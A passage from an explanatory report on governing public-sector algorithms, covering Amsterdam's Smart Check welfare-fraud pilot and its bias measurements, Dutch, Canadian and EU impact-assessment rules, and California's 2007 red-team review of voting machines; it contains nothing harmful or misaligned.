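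Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had treated one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The past cases also differed from the applications it would later score. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, explains that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

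Amsterdam was still much more careful than other cities. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, records separate assessments of Smart Check's effects on data protection and human rights, and a general AI impact assessment. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

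### Advice from welfare recipients

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised city staff to stop the project in March 2022. Staff had first presented it to the council in late 2021. By the council's figures, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it thought that scoring everyone was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

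The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The council had improved the design but had no power over the decision it cared about most. Elected city councillors had little more influence, because they learned of the live pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved it because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but their argument about proportionality did not depend on that fear. The city could have answered the argument by stating in advance how many needless investigations it would accept for each real error found.

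### Choosing a measure of fairness

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was fair depended on how the city counted the model's mistakes. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, with the first two rows converted to numbers per 1,000 applicants.

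| Original model | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people per 1,000 applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city had instead compared the share of flags that were wrong, it would have concluded that the model treated Dutch citizens worse. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on the other.

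The city's choice was defensible, but it did not give innocent people equal protection. In these figures, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch citizens had nothing to investigate, compared with about 403 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch citizens, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for an innocent Dutch citizen.

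The test also showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants whose cases had not, they did the reverse. The corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

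The developers had corrected the model only for nationality. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to a smaller group such as women with a migration background. The public Algorithm Register nevertheless described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics".

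### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. According to Çapkurt, the city told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, though nobody did. Staff completed a checklist before passing a flagged application to an investigator, and another employee made the final decision. A high score could therefore lead to an investigation, but could not by itself cause anyone to lose their benefit.

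The bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. The pilot mainly produced more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find anything than before.

The city's own account is more favourable. openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that the city consulted, also cites the final evaluation as showing that the model selected applications more effectively.

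The pilot's design makes this disagreement hard to settle. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, which left nothing to compare it with. The procedure Çapkurt describes supports the second account, because only flagged applications went to the checking staff. The city could have learned more by having caseworkers also select from a random sample of the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

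The pilot was also too small to show whether the bias against women was real. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would have needed about 5,500 applications, or roughly a year's worth at the pilot's pace. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months, but it planned to keep refining the model and would have had to start counting applications again after each change.

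Some of the trouble was predictable from the training data before the pilot. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 past cases deserve investigation, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 25% of its flags are wrong. If only 70 of 1,000 new applications deserve investigation, it makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 82% are wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the score needed for a flag too low, and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of investigations.

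The change in the direction of the bias was much harder to foresee. The correction had worked on past applications, and Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain why it failed on new ones. Even if chance caused part of the change, the pilot showed that the earlier result did not guarantee how the model would treat new applicants.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 De Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition, and it could not rule out bias "with certainty". The councillors endorsed the decision the following April. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and argues that the alderman should have asked how much was acceptable. If the city had set a limit before the pilot, it could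 also have worked out how many applications it needed to test.

The checks arguably worked. The city tested the model on real people for a few months, kept humans in charge of the decisions, and stopped when it found a problem. The findings reached an official who had the power to stop the pilot and was willing to use it. Politics made this easier, since Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot that contained "enormous bias". After the childcare scandal, an Amsterdam politician had more to fear from continuing than from stopping. In Australia, the promised savings had given ministers an incentive to continue.

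The project's critics think the city should have asked at the beginning whether to build such a model. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, worried that all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, because the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

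IJmker also thought the money might have been better spent on staff who could contact people in person. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The cost alone is a weak objection, because the city projected that a successful model would have recovered it in about three months. The Participation Council's objection is stronger because it would apply even to an accurate model. If 3% of the pilot's 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that was about 47, but the model flagged 408. Some of the other flags were useful because the city was also looking for honest mistakes, but people had reason to ask whether these results justified scoring every applicant.

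The process was still unfair after the city gave up the model, because it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. If the city had dropped the idea for the model in 2019, it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

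But it did not need to build a model to do that. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* (Gemeente Amsterdam), Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Comparing the two should show whether bias influences whom officials suspect. A separate report on human bias in the welfare process was delayed several times and had not appeared by mid-2025. The city also abolished the Participation Council through its *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), so that body will not be there to question the next project.

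### The Dutch human rights assessment

One of the assessments Amsterdam completed was the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials). The Dutch government published this set of questions in 2021 for officials, lawyers and technical staff to discuss together. They consider why they want an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the results. They then work out which fundamental rights it could affect and whether the effect is justified.

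The IAMA therefore includes the question that Smart Check's critics wanted the city to ask first. But Meuwese and colleagues call the guidance rather abstract and procedural, because it explains how to map the effects on people's rights but leaves officials to decide whether those effects are acceptable. Meuwese and colleagues could not tell why Amsterdam had chosen machine learning or why it had not considered fixed rules, which are easier to explain.

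They propose filling the gap with published judgments on particular cases, which other public bodies could follow. In a first attempt, a committee convened by the organisation Algorithm Audit ruled that Rotterdam had used a type of model that was too hard to explain. The committee also listed which personal characteristics a welfare model may and may not use. All three authors have ties to Algorithm Audit, and its judgments are not binding. Still, a department could copy such a list into a tender, which it could not do with a general instruction to respect human rights.

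The IAMA is not generally compulsory. Parliament passed a motion in 2022 asking the government to require it for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them, but Meuwese and colleagues still classed it as "soft law" two years later. The EU AI Act separately requires an assessment of how some systems affect fundamental rights. European data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment for profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

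In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority set out five conditions under which public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law. The bodies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and later check whether it occurs anyway. A human must intervene meaningfully before the profiling has consequences, the selection must not automatically have other significant effects, and the people concerned must be able to find out about it. The government accepted this advice, although its own lawyers had taken a much stricter view that March. Çapkurt thinks the authority misread the law and overlooked the right to private life, on which the SyRI case was decided, and notes that outsiders cannot verify an unpublished assessment.

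Such rules depend on officials recognising that their system profiles people. In 2023 Amsterdam's audit office examined three algorithms that the city said did not profile anyone, including one for detecting illegal subletting, and concluded that all three did. The office suggested that officials and suppliers disliked having their algorithms associated with the word "profiling".

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail, and six failed to meet its basic requirements. In 2024 it surveyed 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, and the court found that the government had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register, so journalists and welfare groups could not have found the others there.

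## Compulsory impact assessments in Canada and the European Union

Dutch officials could mostly choose whether to complete the national human rights assessment, but since April 2020 Canadian federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. The score determines which other checks the system needs. The European Union will require a different kind of assessment from many public bodies starting in December 2027, so only the Canadian rule can be judged on its results so far.

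### Systems that need a Canadian assessment

The Canadian rule comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and management. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This includes systems that use fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning, so the directive would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers tools that only help an officer decide.

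The directive applies to systems that departments build as well as those they buy. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 409 systems in the federal government's first AI register, departments had developed 43% in-house and relied on outside vendors for 38%. A rule that applied only to purchases would have excluded the in-house systems, which were the larger group.

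Systems in test environments are exempt from assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the directive's latest revision, says that a trial doesn't qualify if its results affect real clients. Amsterdam's live pilot would therefore have needed an assessment under this rule. The revised directive took effect in June 2025, and departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for complying with Canadian AI rules.

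### How 106 answers become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these and those about effects on people for up to 52, while the type of decision adds at most 8. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, for steps such as consulting people, checking the data and offering a way to appeal.

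A team subtracts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level.

The table combines the current score bands with the requirements in the Secretariat's November 2024 draft. The Secretariat edited the draft again before the final version appeared, so some details may differ.

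| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside experts, at minimum | None | One | One | Two |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the system decide alone? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who approves its use | Programme's assistant deputy minister | Programme's assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

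An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, and the deputy head is the most senior in the department. From Level II up, anyone refused a benefit must also receive an explanation of how the system contributed to the decision. Some checks apply at every level, including legal advice at the concept stage and testing for bias.

The 2023 version of the directive was weaker at the lower levels, requiring no notice at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II.

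### Scoring a disability benefit system

Suppose a federal department plans to use a model that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends which to refuse. The maximum scores below are official, but the team's points are hypothetical.

| Risk area | Team's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 14 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 31 | 52 |
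| Data | 27 | 55 |
| Total | 96 | 169 |

The total of 96 points is 57% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the team earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%), it gets no deduction. With one more point (80.5%), it gets a 15% deduction, which lowers the score to 81.6. That is 48% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II.

Because of that one point, perhaps for a better audit trail, a human no longer has to make the final decision and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The programme's assistant deputy minister can approve it instead, although the same official is normally responsible for completing the assessment.

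The team could get this deduction without consulting anybody. It needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and consultation is worth only 10, which leaves 67 for other measures.

A team that knows less about its system can also get a lower score, because the official instructions tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. Suppose this team has not found out how the model treats people with several disabilities, or where some of its training data came from, and the true answers would have added 12 of the 96 points. Its score is then 84, or just under 50%, which puts the system at Level II even without the mitigation deduction. In a pre-mortem, by contrast, a participant could give these gaps in knowledge as reasons the project failed.

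The department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it can fill in answers that were unknown the first time. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. This requirement covers a vendor's later changes to its product, which many purchasing rules do not.

### What the outside experts do

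Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the outside experts should first check the team's answers against the documents to see whether the level is right. If the assessment needs correcting, they should discuss the errors with the department and wait until the team has dealt with them before continuing. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the design of the model. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

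The review is serious, but the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers should see the model "where possible", but they need not reproduce its results. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, and it only has to consider publishing its response. The review is advisory, in the sense used for the earlier cases, but the department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch.

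A bigger weakness is that the team's own answers determine whether outside experts must be involved. Outside experts become compulsory only at Level II, so if the team wrongly scores its system at Level I, none has to check the answers.

The directive gives the government better access to software than many of the American contracts described earlier. A department that uses proprietary software must make sure the government can inspect and test it, and can authorise outsiders to do so, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. Because the directive ties this access to specific occasions, a department that wants outsiders to attack the product before launch would be wise to put that in the contract too.

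### The Canadian record

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article about the directive, cites a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been published, by the Treasury Board. By April 2024 there were 18, according to Western News (2024). In August 2024, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department.

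The government's AI register, released in November 2025, lists many more systems. Of its 409 systems, about 39%, or 160, were already in production. Departments did not necessarily skip more than a hundred assessments, because the counts are from different years and many of the systems are tools for searching documents or drafting text, which the directive does not cover. Das and colleagues classify 86% of the systems as internal, but some internal tools help officers assess claims, so the number that needed an assessment is probably well above the remaining 14%, or about 57 systems.

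Readers of the register still need to know which systems have an assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests linking to the available assessments and observes that departments are meant to publish them "(and some are)". According to the OECD, the government compiled the register from assessments as well as the answers to parliamentary questions and requests under the access to information law. Using these other sources makes sense for tools outside the directive, but it also shows that the assessments did not give the government a complete picture of its AI.

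One published assessment shows that a system can receive a low score even when it matters to people. The federal employment department has a model that identifies employment insurance claims where a recalculation would not change anything. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it 30 points on an older questionnaire and place it at Level I, so the directive required neither a peer review nor a notice. If the model is wrong, a claimant could receive the wrong amount. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but people are less likely to ask if nobody has told them about the model. Requiring notice at every level, as the Secretariat proposed in 2024, would help claimants know to ask.

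Other systems score higher. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases at Level II. The department did this assessment during the design phase, before it had finished the product. A couple of examples cannot show what level is typical.

In its third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said that the problems it found "highlight critical gaps" in the directive's ability to support transparency, accountability and fairness. It recommended testing models as well as their data for bias, and publishing assessments before launch. In 2023, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* introduced a requirement to publish before launch. Until then, a department could publish an assessment after the system's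 decisions had begun to affect people.

It is hard to tell whether an assessment has ever stopped a Canadian project, because the published record would rarely show it. Departments must publish the final results for systems they are about to use, and a team that abandons a project after the first questionnaire never reaches that point. Readers also can't see from a final assessment alone what the team changed along the way. The Secretariat could show both by publishing the design-stage answers beside the final ones, along with a short list of the projects departments dropped.

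### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The Act has no points or levels.

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as a company running a public hospital. It also applies to organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt from this duty.

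The organisation must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

For the disability benefit model, the department would have to name people with several disabilities as a group at risk if it knew they were likely to be wrongly refused more often. It would also have to explain what would happen after a wrong refusal. Article 27 does not require it to run any applications through the model to find out how often wrong refusals occur. The department can rely partly on the vendor's information about risks, and in similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor.

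When the assessment is complete, the organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The organisation does not have to wait for approval. The regulator can order changes to a dangerous system or have it withdrawn, but this power does not depend on the assessment. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, but the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are not.

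Unlike the Canadian directive, the EU's AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so Article 27 would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. Article 27 also requires an assessment before first use rather than before purchase, so a public body could sign a ten-year contract and only then discover a serious risk to people's rights.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July. As The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefit decisions, and so to Article 27. The second applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

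Some governments have already piloted such assessments. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on pilots of the Dutch rights assessment and recommended exploring how to align it with Article 27 and clarifying how it relates to the other assessments that officials complete. A department that has to complete several overlapping assessments may well copy its answers from one to the next.

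The table puts the five questions from the first section to the Canadian and EU rules.

| Question | Canada's directive | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the assessment? | Any system that makes or supports a decision about a client | First use of most high-risk AI by public bodies and some companies |
| How independent are its authors? | The department's own team, with outside reviewers from Level II | The organisation that will use the system |
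| What may they examine? | The plan and documents, and the model where possible | The intended use and the vendor's information |
| Who receives the findings? | The public | The regulator, with a summary in an EU database |
| Who has stopping power? | The department at Levels I–III, the Treasury Board at Level IV | The organisation itself; the regulator has separate powers |

In Canada, only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department. Few systems are likely to reach that level, because a system whose team earns the mitigation deduction stays below it unless its risk score is more than about 88% of the maximum. At Level III the deputy head decides, much as the head of CMS, who had promised to launch HealthCare.gov, signed its authorisation.

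### Contract clauses for European buyers

A public body can't assess a product properly if the vendor refuses to explain it. The European Commission's community of public buyers therefore offers model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The high-risk version follows the AI Act's requirements, so the vendor promises to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The buyer also gets the right to audit the vendor's compliance.

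The clauses are voluntary and bind a vendor only when a public body includes them in a signed contract. Buyers can use them now instead of waiting until December 2027, and a small town can copy them rather than pay a lawyer to write its own.

They are an addition to a contract and leave payment, acceptance of the product and liability to the main agreement. Those are the terms that give a buyer leverage when a test goes badly. A city that wants to withhold payment until the vendor fixes a serious flaw has to say so in the main contract.

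### Questionnaires and adversarial testing

Both rules depend heavily on people describing effects that they already expect. The main objection is that a team that believes in its product has little reason to imagine the worst it could do. Fenwick McKelvey, a Canadian researcher, told Research Money that the questionnaire format might limit how well the tool can evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. An older version had about 80 questions and would take at least 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. A team could hardly search for obscure failures in that time, although gathering the information beforehand would take longer.

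Governments have used impact assessments for decades in other fields, with mixed results. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of the research, reports that officials often start them late and do the minimum. In the Dutch case it cites, the timing left little room to consider alternatives. Much of that research is about regulation and the environment, but a manager who has already chosen a system has the same incentive to treat the assessment mainly as a form to complete.

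Kozlowska (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, summarises another criticism, that the impacts an organisation measures are only an indirect guide to the harm people suffer. For example, a department might record a wrong refusal as reversible because applicants can appeal, even though an applicant could lose their home during the appeal.

The questionnaire is useful because it forces a department to write down and publish its assumptions, so that other people can find the mistakes. In the employment insurance case, for example, anyone can criticise the lack of compulsory notice because the department had to publish its answers. The Canadian tool also includes questions that a technical team might prefer to avoid, such as whether the project needs new legal authority. If Robodebt's planners had been required to answer that question publicly, they would have had to disclose the legal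 problem or publish a false answer.

The questions can also cover problems that other people have already found. In a draft of recent changes to the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees had raised possible harms from the current service. A team can answer this by searching its own complaints file, with little need to imagine what might go wrong.

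Disclosure helps only if somebody reads the answers and can act on them. Das and colleagues worry that Canada's AI register offers "visibility without contestability", because it describes what the tools do but includes little about their uncertainty or how staff use them. An impact assessment contains more of this information, but a person whose benefit has stopped is unlikely to search a government data portal for the PDF.

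Adversarial testing can reveal problems that disclosure cannot, because nobody in the department knows about them yet. Suppose the disability benefit model wrongly refuses one in ten applicants who have both a physical disability and a mental illness. The team could honestly write that wrong refusals would be serious and that it expects them to be rare. Testers who invented 50 such applications would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). They could then show the deputy head a specific application that the system had wrongly refused.

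A good impact assessment should reveal that the department had no legal authority for the model, a problem testers would be unlikely to notice. Testers can also use the assessment to decide what to test. If the department's form lists people with several disabilities as a group at risk, the first applicants the testers invent should be from that group.

The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with the assessment first and red-teaming afterwards. Amsterdam used both on Smart Check, and measured the model's biases through the testing. At every impact level, Canada's directive already requires testing for bias and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for accuracy. But a department can satisfy a requirement to test by measuring average accuracy, without trying to make the system fail.

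AIGS Canada, a group concerned with the governance and safety of AI, proposes going further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It wants compulsory scenario planning and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would place the burden of proof on the department, which would be excessive for a tool that sorts routine letters but reasonable for one at Level III or IV. A simpler change would be to give unknown answers the highest score instead of the lowest, so that teams have a reason to find out.

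Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, rather than the agencies that use them, to carry out and document adversarial testing. A benefits office that uses one of these models would gain some protection, since the developer should have looked for dangerous behaviour in general. But the developer would have no particular reason to test how the model handles that office's forms, its eligibility rules or an applicant with two disabilities.

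## California's 2007 red-team review of voting machines

A public body that wants the exact product it uses attacked as a test usually has to arrange the attack itself, as California did in 2007. Secretary of State Debra Bowen, who had taken office that January and oversaw the state's elections, hired university researchers to test three voting systems that the state had already certified and counties had already bought. The researchers defeated the security of all three. On 3 August, Bowen withdrew the state's approval of each system and restored it the same day with about 40 conditions.

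The systems came from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Forty-three of the state's 58 counties, with 9 million registered voters, used them, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose security group attacked the Sequoia system.

### Certification as a condition of sale

California's counties run elections and buy the equipment, but no county may buy or use a voting system without the secretary of state's approval. The secretary must also review approved systems periodically, and may withdraw approval from any that prove defective or unacceptable. *County of San Diego v. Bowen* (Irion, 2008), an appeal court judgment on one of Secretary of State Bowen's conditions, sets out these rules. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007) adds that Bowen could make vendors pay towards the review, and could start withdrawing approval at once if a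 vendor refused to take part.

Bowen originally planned to review eight systems. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that vendors kept four of them out of the review because they did not intend any county to use those systems after 1 January 2008. Another vendor, ES&S, wanted Los Angeles County to keep using its InkaVote Plus system, but did not give the reviewers everything they needed until 26 June, too late for them to test the system. Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus because ES&S had failed to cooperate.

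A different team then tested InkaVote Plus and found serious flaws. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* let Los Angeles use it to print ballots for voters who needed an audio version and to warn voters about mistakes, but not to count official votes. A city can't put this kind of pressure on an AI vendor if it has signed a contract without a right to inspect the software.

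### Seven weeks of testing

Researchers read the vendors' documents and earlier test reports, searched the source code for weaknesses and tried to tamper with working machines. The plan also called for volunteers with a broad range of disabilities to cast test votes. Matt Bishop of the University of California, Davis, led the red teams and the accessibility work, and David Wagner of Berkeley led the rest. Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* puts the number of researchers at 42. Deirdre Mulligan, who worked on the document review, later criticised in *Procurement as Policy* the way governments buy algorithms.

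The red teams followed a resolution that a federal advisory committee on voting standards had passed in January 2005. The resolution called for "open-ended research for vulnerabilities" by testers with the complete source code, the documentation and working hardware. Testers were not to rule out dishonest vendor employees or well-funded attackers. The red teams and code reviewers also shared their findings so that each could follow up the other's leads.

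They worked from 31 May to 20 July, mostly under secure conditions at the state's offices in Sacramento. Bowen's office estimated the cost at $1.8 million and planned to share it with the vendors. That estimate was about 0.4% of the roughly $450 million California had spent or set aside to upgrade its voting equipment.

Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, concluded that the red teams could compromise the technology and security of all three systems. The code reviewers identified the flaws that made this possible. Their summary on Diebold, quoted in Rubin (2007), *California source code study results*, describes "serious design flaws" that attackers could exploit to affect an election. The reviewers warned that many attacks on the Hart system would be extremely hard to detect and correct. Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007) found significant weaknesses throughout the Sequoia system.

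None of the systems met federal accessibility standards either, according to The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*, an account by a campaigning website. In the later tests of InkaVote Plus, some people using the audio ballot chose a candidate, then changed their minds and tried to write in another name. The machine appeared to accept the new name but printed a ballot marked for the first candidate. A security specialist looking for ways to rig an election could easily have missed this accessibility fault.

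Federal testers and the state had certified all of this equipment before the counties bought it. Bowen called the counties victims of an inadequate federal process. All four systems had serious flaws that the earlier testers had missed or tolerated, though four is a small sample.

### The conditions and their cost

Bowen favoured systems whose results people could easily check. Optical scanners read marked paper ballots, which officials can recount by hand. A direct recording electronic (DRE) machine stores votes in memory, so officials have to check its count against a printed record. Counties could therefore keep their scanners, with tighter security. They could use Diebold and Sequoia DREs only for early voting and, on election day, to provide one machine per polling place for disabled voters, and they had to count every vote on those machines by hand. Bowen did not limit the number of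 Hart DREs because, according to EFF, a digital rights group, they were less vulnerable in some ways.

All counties using the three systems had to reinstall the software, disable unneeded ports and keep records of who had handled the machines. Bowen also banned modems and wireless connections. If a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and check all its votes by hand.

State law already required a hand count in 1% of precincts, the small areas into which counties divide their voters. Bowen raised this to 10% for any contest with a margin below half a percentage point. If somebody altered the results in ten of a contest's 500 precincts, a hand count of five random precincts (1%) would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one, and a count of 50 (10%) would have about a 65% chance. The extra work makes most sense in a close contest, where a few altered precincts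 could change the winner.

The limit on DREs affected 21 counties most. Stephen Weir, president of the association of county election officials, said in Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* that switching to paper ballots would cost them about $18 million if they counted the ballots centrally. Putting scanners in about 10,000 polling places would cost about $66 million. Even the cheaper option was ten times the cost of the review, which is a good argument for doing such a review before buying the machines.

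Only some counties had grant money left. Some had contracts that required the vendor to replace any equipment that lost its certification. These contracts shifted the risk of decertification to the company that had designed the machines, and buyers of other software could ask for the same protection.

### Objections to the review

The vendors said the test was unfair. In ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*, Sequoia called it "a helpful theoretical exercise" with unrealistic procedures, and Diebold had similar concerns. County representatives complained that the researchers had received information that real hackers would have to discover.

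The researchers had good answers to this criticism. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes Matt Blaze, who led one of the source-code teams, as saying that the red teams succeeded because the built-in security did not work properly. Bowen pointed out the Sequoia testers had found a way to change results and hide their tracks without the source code or a password. A dishonest vendor employee would have inside knowledge anyway. The researchers also had only seven weeks, while a real attacker could prepare for years. Bishop considered the lack of time the study's major problem.

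Weir's better objection was that the researchers had tested the machines "without any defenses". Bishop's report says that the red teams made no assumptions about the safeguards that vendors, the state or counties might have adopted. Their results therefore show that the machines were not secure on their own, but not how likely anyone was to steal an election in California. Guards and locked storerooms might have prevented some of the attacks.

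Officials needed evidence that the safeguards protecting the machines worked. Testers examining InkaVote Plus removed its tamper-proof seals and replaced them without leaving a trace. A fuller review would have had the red teams attack machines while county staff guarded them as they would in an election.

County officials could have helped design such a test. McIntosh (2007) wrote to Bowen for the California State Association of Counties, complaining that Bowen had left them out of the review despite several requests. Some toured the testing site, but Bowen said concerns about trade secrets had made it hard to involve them. Her staff were still compiling the counties' security procedures in mid-July, when the testing was nearly over.

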